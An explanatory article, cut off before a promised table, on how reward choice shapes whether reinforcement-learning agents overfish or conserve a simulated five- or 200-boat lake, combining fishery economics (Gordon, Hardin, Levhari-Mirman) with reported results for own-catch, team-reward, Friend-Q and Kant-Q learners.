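# How reward design decides whether reinforcement-learning agents overfish or conserve a shared fishery

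## What is a fishery game, and how does an agent learn to play it?

A fishery game is a simplified model of fishing in which several players repeatedly catch fish from a shared stock, and the fish they leave behind breed. Economists have long used such models to explain overfishing. In the computer-science versions, the players are programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error how much to catch. The game's designer chooses the reward each agent is trained to increase, which can be its own catch, the whole fleet's catch, or some measure of how well the group does. The question is which of these rewards conserve the fish, and who loses out as a result.

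### Stock, flow and the tragedy of the commons

Fish in open water are a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep anyone out, and every ton one boat lands is a ton the others cannot have. Pastures, groundwater and irrigation systems have the same properties. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) divides a renewable resource of this kind into a stock and a flow. The stock is the fish now in the water, and the flow is the new growth, whose size depends on the stock. Over-harvesting means taking so much that the stock yields less later than it could have.

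A boat that lands one more ton of fish keeps the whole ton, but the stock then grows less, which lowers everyone's future catch. Perolat and colleagues summarise economic theory as predicting that users will keep taking more as long as their gain from one more unit exceeds their own share of the damage. A single boat that holds back gives up its ton and still loses future catch to the others' fishing. If every boat follows this logic, the stock runs down, a result economists call the tragedy of the commons.

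During fieldwork on Prince Edward Island in 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon found many more traps and fishermen than before but no larger landings (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he traced such waste to the lack of an owner. Fishermen keep joining until the value of the average catch per unit of effort only just covers the cost of that effort, although the fleet as a whole would earn most if they stopped joining earlier. The surplus that the fishery could have earned disappears.

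The popular name comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" appeared in *Science* in 1968. Hardin worried mainly about human population growth, and he used the example of a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gains by adding another animal, so the herdsmen keep adding them until the pasture is ruined. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that he does not mention Gordon, and Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that the two men were concerned with different losses. Hardin feared the physical exhaustion of the resource, while Gordon was concerned with wasted value, which can be large even where plenty of fish remain.

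### The rules of the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, designed a lake that is small enough to play by hand. They built it for agents that run on language models. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, rebuilt it with a short list of possible requests, so that much simpler learning programs could play. With five boats the rules are these:

1. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full.
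2. Each month every boat asks for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons, without knowing what the others are asking for.
3. If the lake holds enough, every boat gets its request. If it does not, the fish go out one ton at a time, each to a boat drawn at random from those still short of their request, until the lake is empty.
4. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. No fish regrow and nobody catches anything again.
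5. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, and the next month begins. One complete play, or episode, lasts 12 months.

If the boats take $H$ tons from a stock of $S$ and leave at least 5, next month's stock is $\min(100,\ 2(S-H))$. The fleet can take half of any stock without shrinking it, because the other half doubles. Piatti and colleagues call this amount the sustainability threshold. For a full lake it is 50 tons, or 10 per boat. Leaving 50 tons in the water also produces the most new fish, another 50 tons, whereas leaving 80 produces only 20 because the lake holds at most 100. There are no fuel bills or wages in this game, so Gordon's wasted effort cannot arise, and any loss comes from how fishing affects the stock.

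If every boat shows restraint and asks for 10 tons, the fleet lands 50 tons, the other 50 double, and the second month starts with 100 tons again. If every boat grabs and asks for 15, the fleet lands 75 tons and the remaining 25 double to 50. In the second month the boats again ask for 75 tons in total, but only 50 are left, so the lottery in rule 3 allocates all 50. The table shows one possible result of that lottery.

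| Month | Stock under restraint | Catch of each boat | Stock under grabbing | Catches of the five boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 13, 11, 10, 9, 7 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Total | | 30 | | 28, 26, 25, 24, 22 |

The grabbing fleet is ahead for the first two months, by the end of which it has caught 125 tons and the other fleet 100. Its total stays at 125 tons, while the other fleet's rises to 150 by the end of the third month and 600 over a full year. If every boat had asked for 20 tons or more, the game would have ended in the first month with an average catch of 20 tons per boat.

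### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting, receiving a number, and adjusting, without being told what a good catch is. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. The lake has eleven states: a stock of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 tons at the start of the month, or a collapsed lake. The action is one of the eight possible requests. The reward is the number the agent receives after each step, in the simplest case its own catch in tons (an own-catch reward). A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes, for instance "ask for 10 tons when the lake is full and for nothing otherwise".

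An agent that cared only about this month's reward would always ask for as much as it could get. Training therefore aims at the return, a sum of rewards over time in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the present month counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value that Bharadwaj and colleagues use, the three months of restraint are worth $10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1$ to a boat. The boat in the middle of the grabbing fleet, which catches 15 tons and then 10, gets $15 + 9 = 24$. We can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the game ends after each step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ suits a boat that expects to fish for roughly ten more months. In *Kant-Q*, the lake resets after twelve months, but the boats learn as if fishing continued forever. If every boat knew which month was the last,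 none would have a reason to leave fish behind that month.

The objective is the quantity that training maximises. It combines the reward, how rewards add up over time, and whose outcomes are included. Two designers can both measure reward in tons of fish caught and still set different objectives if one discounts future catches more steeply or also counts the neighbours' catches.

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to pursue such an objective. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, 88 entries on the lake. Each entry is an estimate of the return that follows if the boat makes request $a$ at stock $s$ and afterwards always makes the request with the highest entry. After every month the agent corrects the entry that it has just used:

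$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next month's stock, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. Suppose the lake is full, the entry for asking for 10 tons is 40, and the highest entry for a full lake is 50. The boat asks for 10 tons and gets them, the other boats do the same, and the lake fills up again. The bracket comes to $10 + 0.9 \times 50 = 55$. With a step size of 0.1, the entry rises from 40 to $0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 55 = 41.5$. In *Kant-Q*, the step size shrinks from 1 at an entry's first update to about 0.2 at its tenth, so early experience moves the table more than later experience does.

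An agent that always picked its highest entry might never discover that another request is better, so it sometimes explores by acting at random. In the usual method, ε-greedy exploration, the agent draws uniformly from all possible actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-rated one. On this lake, exploration leads to heavier fishing because the eight possible requests average 21.25 tons, more than twice a boat's sustainable share. If all five boats already rated 10 tons highest at a full lake but explored with ε = 0.5, the main setting in *Kant-Q*, they would together ask for about 78 tons on average. Even with ε = 0.1, the average would be about 56 tons, a little over the threshold.

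A table works for eleven states, but not for an agent that navigates by camera images. Perolat and colleagues trained agents in a game common in this field, where the resource is apples on a two-dimensional map and each agent observes only a window of pixels around itself. In this game, a neural network replaces the table and estimates $Q$ for new images, but the principle of the update stays the same.

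Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, a network that gives each action a probability, instead of using a table of values to choose actions. The program plays for a while, then computes an advantage for each action, which estimates how much better things went than is normal for that state. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Large adjustments can ruin a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, guards against this by comparing the new probability of an action with its old one. Once that ratio has moved more than, for example, 20 per cent in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. If a boat used to ask for 10 tons with probability 0.30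 and the action had a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.36 improves the objective in that round of training, but raising it further doesn't. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82, while the same method with no limit on the change averaged −0.39. PPO is still a common starting point, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the background for its own method.

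### Several learners at once

With five boats the next stock depends on all five requests, so the problem is no longer one agent's. The formal model is a Markov game. It consists of a number of agents $N$, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and everybody's actions together, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Agent $i$, whose reward function is $f^i$, tries to make its own return as large as possible on average:

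$$G^i = r^i_0 + \gamma r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \dots, \qquad \text{where } r^i_t = f^i(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t)$$

Agent $i$'s reward and the next state both depend on the other agents' actions. Every boat on the lake observes the full state, but each agent in the apple game sees only part of the state, so that game is partially observed.

Most of the experiments use independent learning, in which each agent trains on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. The boat from before, whose entry for 10 tons at a full lake is now 41.5, again asks for 10 tons and gets them, but this time the other four boats ask for 20 each. The lake drops to 10 tons and recovers to only 20. If the highest entry for a stock of 20 tons is 12, the bracket comes to $10 + 0.9 \times 12 = 20.8$, and the entry falls to about 39.4. The same action in the same state led to a different update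 because the other boats acted differently.

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the correct values if a single agent learns in an environment with fixed rules, keeps revisiting every entry in its table, and shrinks its step sizes at a suitable rate. In a shared fishery, the rules each boat faces are not fixed, because the other boats are learning too. The lake behaves differently in a boat's thousandth episode than in its first, partly in response to what that boat has been doing. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge the broken assumption but apply single-agent Q-learning anyway, because they want to describe what such learners do, not prescribe how they should learn. In their apple game, an agent alone on the map improves steadily with training, but when there are several agents, more training does not reliably bring higher returns.

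The order of events can also matter. Early in training, when the boats' requests are close to random, four of them ask for about 85 of the 100 tons on average. A fifth boat that leaves fish in the water in those months will seldom find them there later, so its table will show little benefit from leaving them. Whether that estimate ever changes depends on what the other boats have learned by then.

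### Measuring how the group fares

No single number is enough to score a group of agents with partly opposed interests, as the return is for one agent. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed four social metrics, which are computed from a whole episode and describe the group's outcome. In these metrics, $R^i$ denotes agent $i$'s total reward over an episode of $T$ steps.

Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step:

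$$U = \frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}$$

The restrained fleet scores 50 tons a month over its three months and the grabbing fleet 41.7. Piatti and colleagues use the same word for the total catch as a share of what the fleet would land by taking the full lake's threshold of 50 tons every month, capped at 1. By that definition, restraint scores $150/150 = 1$ and grabbing $125/150 = 0.83$. Over all twelve months, grabbing drops to $125/600 = 0.21$. The cap is needed because a fleet that showed restraint for eleven months and emptied the lake in the twelfth would land 650 tons, more than the 600 it is measured against.

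Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality in incomes:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

$E$ is 1 when all boats have the same total. If one of five boats took everything, it would be 0.2, not 0. For the restrained fleet, $E = 1$. For the grabbing fleet, with totals of 28, 26, 25, 24 and 22, the differences between the ten pairs of boats add up to 28. The formula counts each pair twice, so $E = 1 - 56/(2 \times 5 \times 125)$, or about 0.96. The grabbing fleet's catch is very equal even though the lake's fish are gone, which is one reason to read the metrics together.

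Sustainability, in the narrow sense of this metric, is the average time at which rewards arrive. For each agent one takes the average of the steps on which it received something, and then averages over the agents:

$$\mathrm{Sust} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i, \qquad t^i = \text{average of } t \text{ over the steps with } r^i_t > 0$$

Under restraint, catches come in months 1, 2 and 3, so the score is 2, while under grabbing they come only in months 1 and 2, so the score is 1.5. A higher score means fish were still left to catch later in the episode.

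Peace applies only where agents can interfere with each other. In the apple game an agent can fire a beam that removes another from play for 25 steps. With $I^i_t = 1$ when agent $i$ is out of play at step $t$ and 0 otherwise,

$$P = \frac{NT - \sum_i \sum_t I^i_t}{T}$$

which is the average number of agents in play. The lake has no beam, so peace there would always be 5.

Survival time is the number of months in which the lake could be fished, including the month of collapse, with a maximum of 12. The grabbing fleet survives 2 months. Piatti and colleagues also report a survival rate, the share of runs that reach month 12.

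Over-usage is the share of catches that exceed the sustainability threshold, counted over all boats and all months survived:

$$O = \frac{\text{number of catches above the threshold}}{N \times \text{months survived}}$$

The meaning of over-usage depends on whose threshold one uses. The formula in *Cooperate or Collapse*, read literally, compares one boat's catch with the amount the whole fleet could safely take, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. Bharadwaj and colleagues divide that amount by the number of boats, so any catch above 10 tons counts as over-usage. By their measure, the grabbing fleet's over-usage is 100 per cent, since in the second month, with 50 tons in the lake and a fair share of 5 tons, even the boat with the smallest catch landed 7.

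## When does it pay a self-interested agent to leave fish in the water?

Whether an agent has any reason to leave fish in the water can be worked out with simple arithmetic before training. It depends on how fast the fish breed, how much the agent discounts future catches, and how many of the new fish other agents catch.

### A boat with the lake to itself

Suppose the lake has one owner, who can catch any amount. A ton caught now is worth 1. A ton left in the water becomes two tons next month, which are worth $2\gamma$ now, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The owner therefore does at least as well by leaving a ton if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, but only for the first 50 tons, which are enough to refill the lake. Comparing totals gives the same threshold. Landing 50 tons every month forever is worth $50/(1-\gamma)$ and emptying a full lake once is worth 100, so the two are equal at $\gamma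 = 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, landing 50 tons every month is worth 500, compared with 100 for emptying the lake.

Fish that double every month are easy to conserve. If the stock instead grows by a fraction $g$ each month, a ton left in the water is worth $\gamma(1+g)$, and the owner conserves only if

$$g \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discount rate is about 11 per cent a month. If the stock grows by 5 per cent a month, a ton left in the water is worth only $0.9 \times 1.05 = 0.945$ of a ton caught now, so the owner does best to catch everything at once. This is the core of a result in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973). According to *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016), depletion is best even for the users as a group if the stock, when very small, grows more slowly than they discount the future. Slow breeders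 such as whales are the most at risk of depletion.

Clark's owner has no rivals and makes no mistake. It over-harvests because its objective values emptying the lake now more than having a full one later. High fishing costs can make it pay to leave some fish, since the last few may cost more to find than they sell for. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) shows that if the stock has a minimum viable size and starts out small enough, a sole owner can gain most from extinction at any discount rate. The lake has a crude version of this minimum. Nothing regrows once fewer than 5 tons are left, so even the most patient owner may as well catch the rest.

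### Sharing the new fish

Now let $N$ boats share a lake that holds $20N$ tons. For simplicity, the calculation below ignores the whole-ton catches and the fixed list of requests, so a boat can take any amount, including everything the others leave. Assume that every boat but one always takes its equal share of half the stock, and consider one more ton that the remaining boat could catch or leave.

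1. If the boat leaves the ton, it becomes two tons next month.
2. Half of those two tons is one ton, and each of the other $N-1$ boats takes $1/N$ of it. Together they take $(N-1)/N$.
3. The first boat can have the rest, which is $2 - (N-1)/N = (N+1)/N$ tons.
4. That catch is worth $\gamma(N+1)/N$ now, so leaving the ton pays only if

$$\gamma \ge \frac{N}{N+1}$$

| Boats | Tons returned to a boat for each ton it leaves | Smallest γ at which restraint pays |
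|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.833 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 1.005 | 0.995 |

With five boats and a full lake, the other four take 40 tons. The fifth can take the remaining 60 and end the game, or take 10 a month forever, which is worth 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so it holds back. With 200 boats, the lake holds 4,000 tons and the others take 1,990. A single boat could then take 2,010 tons at once, while 10 tons a month is still worth only 100. If $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the game ends after each month, a self-interested boat holds back only if it expects at least $N+1$ months of fishing, which is six months with five boats and almost 17 years with 200.

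The same reasoning applies to a stock that grows by a fraction $g$, if the other boats take only their equal shares of the growth. A ton left in the water then returns $1 + g/N$ tons to the boat that left it, so each boat faces the same choice as Clark's owner, but with the growth rate divided by the number of boats. Suppose the stock grows by 20 per cent a month and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that leaving fish is worthwhile only if the return exceeds about 11 per cent. A sole owner gets the full 20 per cent and conserves the stock. With two boats, each gains only 10 per cent by leaving fish and does better to strip the lake.

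Mitra and Sorger's *Extinction in common property resource models* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where the resource survives only if its growth rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of players and on how they discount the future. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, that threshold rises with the number of players.

### Two equilibria from one reward

In the simplified lake with five boats and $\gamma = 0.9$, restraint is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Another equilibrium is for every boat to ask for 50 tons. If four boats do this, they request 200 tons from a lake that holds at most 100, so they empty it whatever the fifth boat does. The fifth boat gets 20 tons on average if it also asks for 50, but only 10 if it asks for 10. A higher discount factor doesn't make restraint worthwhile here,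 because no fish are left for later months.

Restraint is worth 100 to each boat and grabbing is worth 20, but under the own-catch reward at $\gamma = 0.9$, both are stable in a fleet of up to nine boats. In a larger fleet, only grabbing is stable. Which outcome a small fleet reaches depends on how the boats learn, and the own-catch learners in *Kant-Q* ended up grabbing.

The actual rules of the lake complicate this in two ways. First, whether restraint pays depends on how the other boats respond to a depleted lake. Suppose four of the five boats follow the best common policy, which includes letting a depleted lake recover, and the fifth takes 50 tons from a full lake. Ten tons remain and regrow to 20, everyone stops fishing for two months, and by the fifth month the lake is full again. Taking the 50 tons raises the value of the fifth boat's catches from 100 to about 119. If the other boats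 instead ask for 10 tons when the lake is full and 50 at any other stock, the fifth boat gets its 50 tons and then only about 4 more before the lake is gone. Those catches are worth less than 54, compared with 100 for restraint, so the boat does better to hold back.

The other complication arises with large fleets, because a boat that can ask for at most 50 tons cannot strip a 4,000-ton lake by itself. If the other 199 boats keep to the best common policy, a boat that asks for 50 tons once gains 40 tons now and loses only about 4 tons' worth of later catches, so it does better by grabbing. But the policy of asking for 10 tons at a full lake and 50 at any other stock works here too. Bharadwaj and colleagues count the stock in whole tons per boat and round down, so even one excessive request makes the next month's lake register as less than full. Every boat then grabs, and the offender gets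 50 tons followed by about 18, worth 66 tons in all. In theory, therefore, the actual rules allow 200 boats to conserve the fish, but the arrangement is very fragile in practice, since a single request for 15 tons is enough to make every boat grab and ruin the lake.

Economists call this kind of policy a trigger strategy, in which players cooperate until somebody cheats, then stop cooperating. The theory behind it is the folk theorem for repeated games. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains that players who value the future enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the others could force them down to. The same review notes that where growth varies by chance, players may mistake a poor season for cheating and punish one another forever. The lake's growth is predictable, but boats that explore at random would set off the punishment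 just as easily.

A threat also has to be worth carrying out. On the lake it is, because once the others grab, each boat does best by grabbing too. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* traces the threat's credibility to a common assumption in such models, that fishing costs the same however few fish remain. If scarce fish are expensive to catch, fishing them to extinction is no longer profitable, so the threat to do so is no longer credible.

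Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, worked out how many users such threats can hold together when scarce fish do cost more to catch. In his model a cheat takes everything worth taking, and the other users respond by fishing the stock down every season to the point where more fishing would lose money. Cooperation survives if

$$N < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{\pi^0 - \pi^*}{\pi^d}$$

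where $\pi^0$ is the whole group's profit per season under cooperation, $\pi^*$ its profit during the punishment, and $\pi^d$ the extra profit from one act of cheating. On the simplified lake these are 50, 0 and 50 tons, so the second fraction is 1. The formula then reduces to the threshold derived above.

Hannesson models a slower-breeding stock that grows by at most 20 per cent a season and is cheap to catch. He finds that threats can keep up to 2 users cooperating at a discount factor of 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99, compared with 9, 19 and 99 under the lake's formula. Raising the maximum growth rate to 50 per cent roughly doubles his numbers. A small difference in costs between users reduces the numbers sharply, often to little more than two, because a user with cheaper boats can keep fishing profitably at stock levels too low for the others to profit. He thought the results were fairly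 encouraging for coastal stocks shared by a few countries, but much less so for the high seas, which almost anyone could enter.

### A known last season

All of this assumes that there is always another month. If the lake closes after month 12 and every boat knows it, no boat has a reason to leave fish behind that month. Even a sole owner would land 50 tons a month for eleven months and then take all 100 tons in the last.

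In a shared lake, grabbing in the final month leads boats to grab in earlier months too. A ton that a boat leaves in month 11 becomes two tons in month 12, when everybody grabs and each boat gets $1/N$ of the stock on average. The boat that left the ton can therefore expect $2/N$ tons in return. With three or more boats that is less than one ton, so leaving it never pays, even at $\gamma = 1$. With two boats it is exactly one ton, so leaving it doesn't pay if there is any discounting. Every boat therefore grabs in month 11 as well, and the same argument then applies to month 10 and so on back to month 1. Threats to retaliate don't help, because no boat can be punished after the final month.

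Even without rivalry, a finite horizon can make it profitable to empty a fishery. *The Codfish Game* (Rasmusen, 2011), a classroom exercise, has eight countries share 112 fish, and whatever they leave grows by half each decade. A country that catches $X$ fish earns $20X - X^2$, so very large catches lose money. In one version, a commission sets every country's catch. If the game lasts five decades, the best plan Rasmusen finds is to catch 26, 44, 55, 63 and 68 fish, which leaves about one and earns 3,341 in total. Building the stock up to 240 fish, which would support a catch of 80 per decade forever, earns only 2,552 or 2,790 over the same period, depending on how fast the commission builds it. If the game has no end, the same commission, still acting for all eight countries, does better by sustaining the stock.

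Computer experiments have to stop somewhere, and their designers must decide whether the task ends there too. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) separates two cases. If the task ends at the time limit, the agent's objective covers only the time up to that point, and the agent should be able to observe how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience of training, the learning program should still add the estimated value of the next state when it cuts the episode off. *Kant-Q* uses the second method. At a full lake under restraint, a boat's update in month 12 is $10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100$, the same as in any other month. If the program treated month 12 as the end of the task, the update would be 10 for a request of 10 tons and as much as 50 for a request of 50.

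A program that confuses the two cases can change the incentives by accident. Suppose five boats cannot see the calendar, but their programs treat month 12 as the end of the lake. One update in twelve then ignores future catches, so on average later catches are weighted by $0.9 \times 11/12 = 0.825$ instead of 0.9. This is below the 0.833 that the simplified calculation requires for restraint to be the better choice. Restraint now appears to be worth about 57 tons, less than the 60 from stripping the lake, even though the reward and the discount factor have not changed. The episode length and the handling of the last step are therefore part of the objective.

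### Over-harvesting without collapse

The lake makes the choice stark because one boat can gain by finishing it off. In the best-known economic model of a shared fishery the fish never run out, and the users still take too many. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, wrote it with international disputes over fishing rights in mind. Their two countries fish one stock $x$, measured so that an unfished stock settles at 1. If they catch $c_1$ and $c_2$, the next stock is

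$$x' = (x - c_1 - c_2)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Here $\alpha$ describes fish growth, not the learning step size. Each country's reward is the logarithm of its own catch, so every doubling of the catch adds the same amount to the reward, and a catch of zero gives a reward of minus infinity. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) solves the model step by step. A shorter derivation of the same fractions starts from the value of a slightly larger stock.

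If a country always takes a fixed fraction of the stock, a stock that is 1 per cent larger today raises today's catch by 1 per cent, the next catch by $\alpha$ per cent, the one after by $\alpha^2$ per cent, and so on. With discounting, the value of the stock is therefore $A \log x$ plus a constant, where

$$A = 1 + \alpha\gamma + (\alpha\gamma)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\alpha\gamma}$$

A sole owner chooses its catch $c$ to maximise $\log c + \alpha\gamma A \log(x-c)$. At the best choice, one more unit of catch adds as much now as it costs later:

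$$\frac{1}{c} = \frac{\alpha\gamma A}{x-c}, \qquad \text{which gives } c = (1-\alpha\gamma)\,x$$

Now add a rival that takes a fraction $\lambda$ of the stock. The first country faces the same problem with only $(1-\lambda)x$ to divide, so it takes the owner's fraction of what the rival leaves. If both behave alike, $\lambda = (1-\alpha\gamma)(1-\lambda)$, and therefore

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\alpha\gamma}{2-\alpha\gamma}, \qquad \text{or } \frac{2(1-\alpha\gamma)}{2-\alpha\gamma} \text{ for the two together}$$

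With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the sole owner takes 55 per cent of the stock each season, while the two rivals together take 71 per cent. The owner's stock settles at 0.45 and yields a catch of 0.248 per season. The rivals' stock settles at 0.29 and yields a combined catch of 0.206, about 17 per cent less every season. The stock never disappears, because scarce fish multiply very fast in this model. An unfished stock of 0.01 grows to 0.1 in one season.

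That safety comes entirely from the growth rule. Amir and Nannerup also consider fish that multiply by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the stock. Each rival then takes $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ of the stock. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two leave about 82 per cent of it, so the fish must grow by more than 22 per cent a season to replace the catch. A sole owner leaves 90 per cent and needs growth of only 11 per cent. As on the simplified lake, two users need twice the growth rate that one owner needs. If the growth rate is between 11 and 22 per cent, the rivals slowly deplete the stock, while a sole owner's stock grows.

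In Levhari and Mirman's solution, the two rival countries base their catches only on the present stock. Fish that one country saves therefore raise the other's next catch, which weakens the reason to save. Amir and Nannerup show that if both countries had to commit in advance to a complete schedule of catches, each would choose the schedule that is best for the pair, because extra fish would no longer lead the other to catch more. The result depends on predictable growth, and few real fishing nations could make and keep such a commitment.

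In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let the two countries react to past catches as well, so either can respond to cheating by returning to the heavier fishing they would do as rivals. Growth and discounting determine whether this threat can support the best joint outcome. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threat is strong enough at $\gamma = 0.9$ but too weak at $\gamma = 0.3$, where the immediate gain from cheating outweighs the later losses.

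Some shared stocks can survive without threats or patience among the people who harvest them. Dasgupta and colleagues model a large population in which each person stops harvesting once another fish is no longer worth the effort. Their standard stock can indefinitely yield at most $rK/4$, where $r$ is its growth rate when small and $K$ is its unfished size. With $r = 0.4$ a year and $K = 1{,}000$ tons, that is 100 tons a year. If 40 people each want 2 tons a year, they take 80 in total, which is what the group would choose, and a healthy stock survives without any rules. If better nets make a third ton worth the effort, the same 40 people want 120 tons a year, and they exhaust the stock in a finite time even though all of them would be better off preserving it.

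## What changes in one fishery when only the objective changes?

With five boats and a discount factor of 0.9, an own-catch reward makes both restraint and grabbing stable, so the incentives alone do not settle what a fleet will learn. In November 2026, Bharadwaj and colleagues reported what happens when boats actually train on the lake. They kept the fish and the eight possible requests the same and compared four kinds of learner:

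- Own-catch learners use ordinary Q-learning, and each boat's reward is its own catch.
- Team-reward learners use the same program, but each boat's reward is the average catch of all the boats.
- Friend-Q learners have an own-catch reward, but each boat assumes that the others will do whatever helps it most.
- Kant-Q learners also have an own-catch reward, but each boat learns only from months in which all boats make the same request.

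As a benchmark, they also computed the best common policy directly from the rules of the lake. Each fleet trained for a million months, in twelve-month episodes that each began with a random stock. Exploration then stopped, and the boats fished for 200 separate years, each starting with a full lake. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Boats | Learner | ε in training | Request at full lake (tons) | Months survived | Catch per boat (tons) | Equality | Over-usage |
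|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Benchmark | – | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 1.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 0.5 | 26.2 | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 | 62% |
| 5 | Own catch | 0.5 | 48.4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 5 | Team reward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0% |
| 5 | Team reward | 0.1 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 | 16% |
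| 5 | Friend-Q | 0.5 | 42.4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 200 | Benchmark | – | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 1.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 0.5 | 22.1 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.61 | 64% |
| 200 | Own catch | 0.5 | 45.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.87 | 99% |
| 200 | Team reward | 0.5 | 18.8 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 | 52% |
| 200 | Team reward | 0.1 | 28.1 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.74 | 79% |

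### Own catch or the fleet's catch

The effect of the reward is clearest in the five-boat fleets with ε = 0.1, where own-catch and team-reward boats use the same program, explore equally often and differ only in their reward. The own-catch boats request 42.8 tons each when the lake is full, empty it in the first month and end the year with 20 tons each. The team-reward boats keep fish in the lake all year and catch 113 tons each, 94 per cent of the benchmark.

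Own-catch boats emptied the lake in the first month in every fleet Bharadwaj and colleagues tried, with 5, 10, 100 or 200 boats and ε at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The boats began with random tables, so early restraint brought them little. No fleet started out restrained, so it is unclear whether own-catch boats would have stayed restrained.

The equality of 0.90 comes from the lottery that shares out the fish when requests exceed the stock. If all five boats want more than they can get, each receives 20 tons on average, and two boats' catches typically differ by about 5 tons. This gives a Gini coefficient of 0.10 even though the boats all behave alike. Because of the lottery, a boat that asks for 50 tons also gets hardly more than one that asks for 30, which is probably why the average request falls a little short of 50.

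*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced Friend-Q, which keeps the own-catch reward but has each boat assume that the others will help it get the most from that reward. Each boat's table has an entry for every combination of requests by all the boats, and the update uses the highest of these entries. A boat does best when it takes 50 tons a month and the other four take nothing. The lake then refills every month, and the arrangement is worth 500 tons to that boat. Every boat works out the same plan with itself as the one that fishes, so they all make large requests and the lake collapses.

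Such a table is also very large, because five boats can combine their requests in $8^5 = 32{,}768$ ways at each stock level. That makes about 360,000 entries, so a million months allow fewer than three updates per entry on average. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading results from so little experience can be. In its predator-prey game, on a grid where the agents had reached only about half of the possible states, a default tie-breaking rule decided which of two learning methods won. The exact Friend-Q figures for the lake therefore deserve little weight, although the Friend-Q boats overfished at all three exploration rates.

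### Why team-reward boats can stop fishing

With ε = 0.5, five boats rewarded as a team ended the year with 2 tons each in a lake full of fish. Boats rewarded for their own catch got ten times as much each by destroying the fish stock.

The boats learn to ask for nothing because half of all actions during training are random. A random request averages 21.25 tons, so with five boats the random half adds up to about 53 tons a month, more than the 50 tons the lake can replace. Whenever a boat does get to choose, the best it can do for the team is to ask for nothing. The boats keep doing so after training, even though the random fishing has stopped.

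The same arithmetic explains the results at other exploration rates. The table below uses the five-boat fleets' average total requests, in tons per month, when the lake is full.

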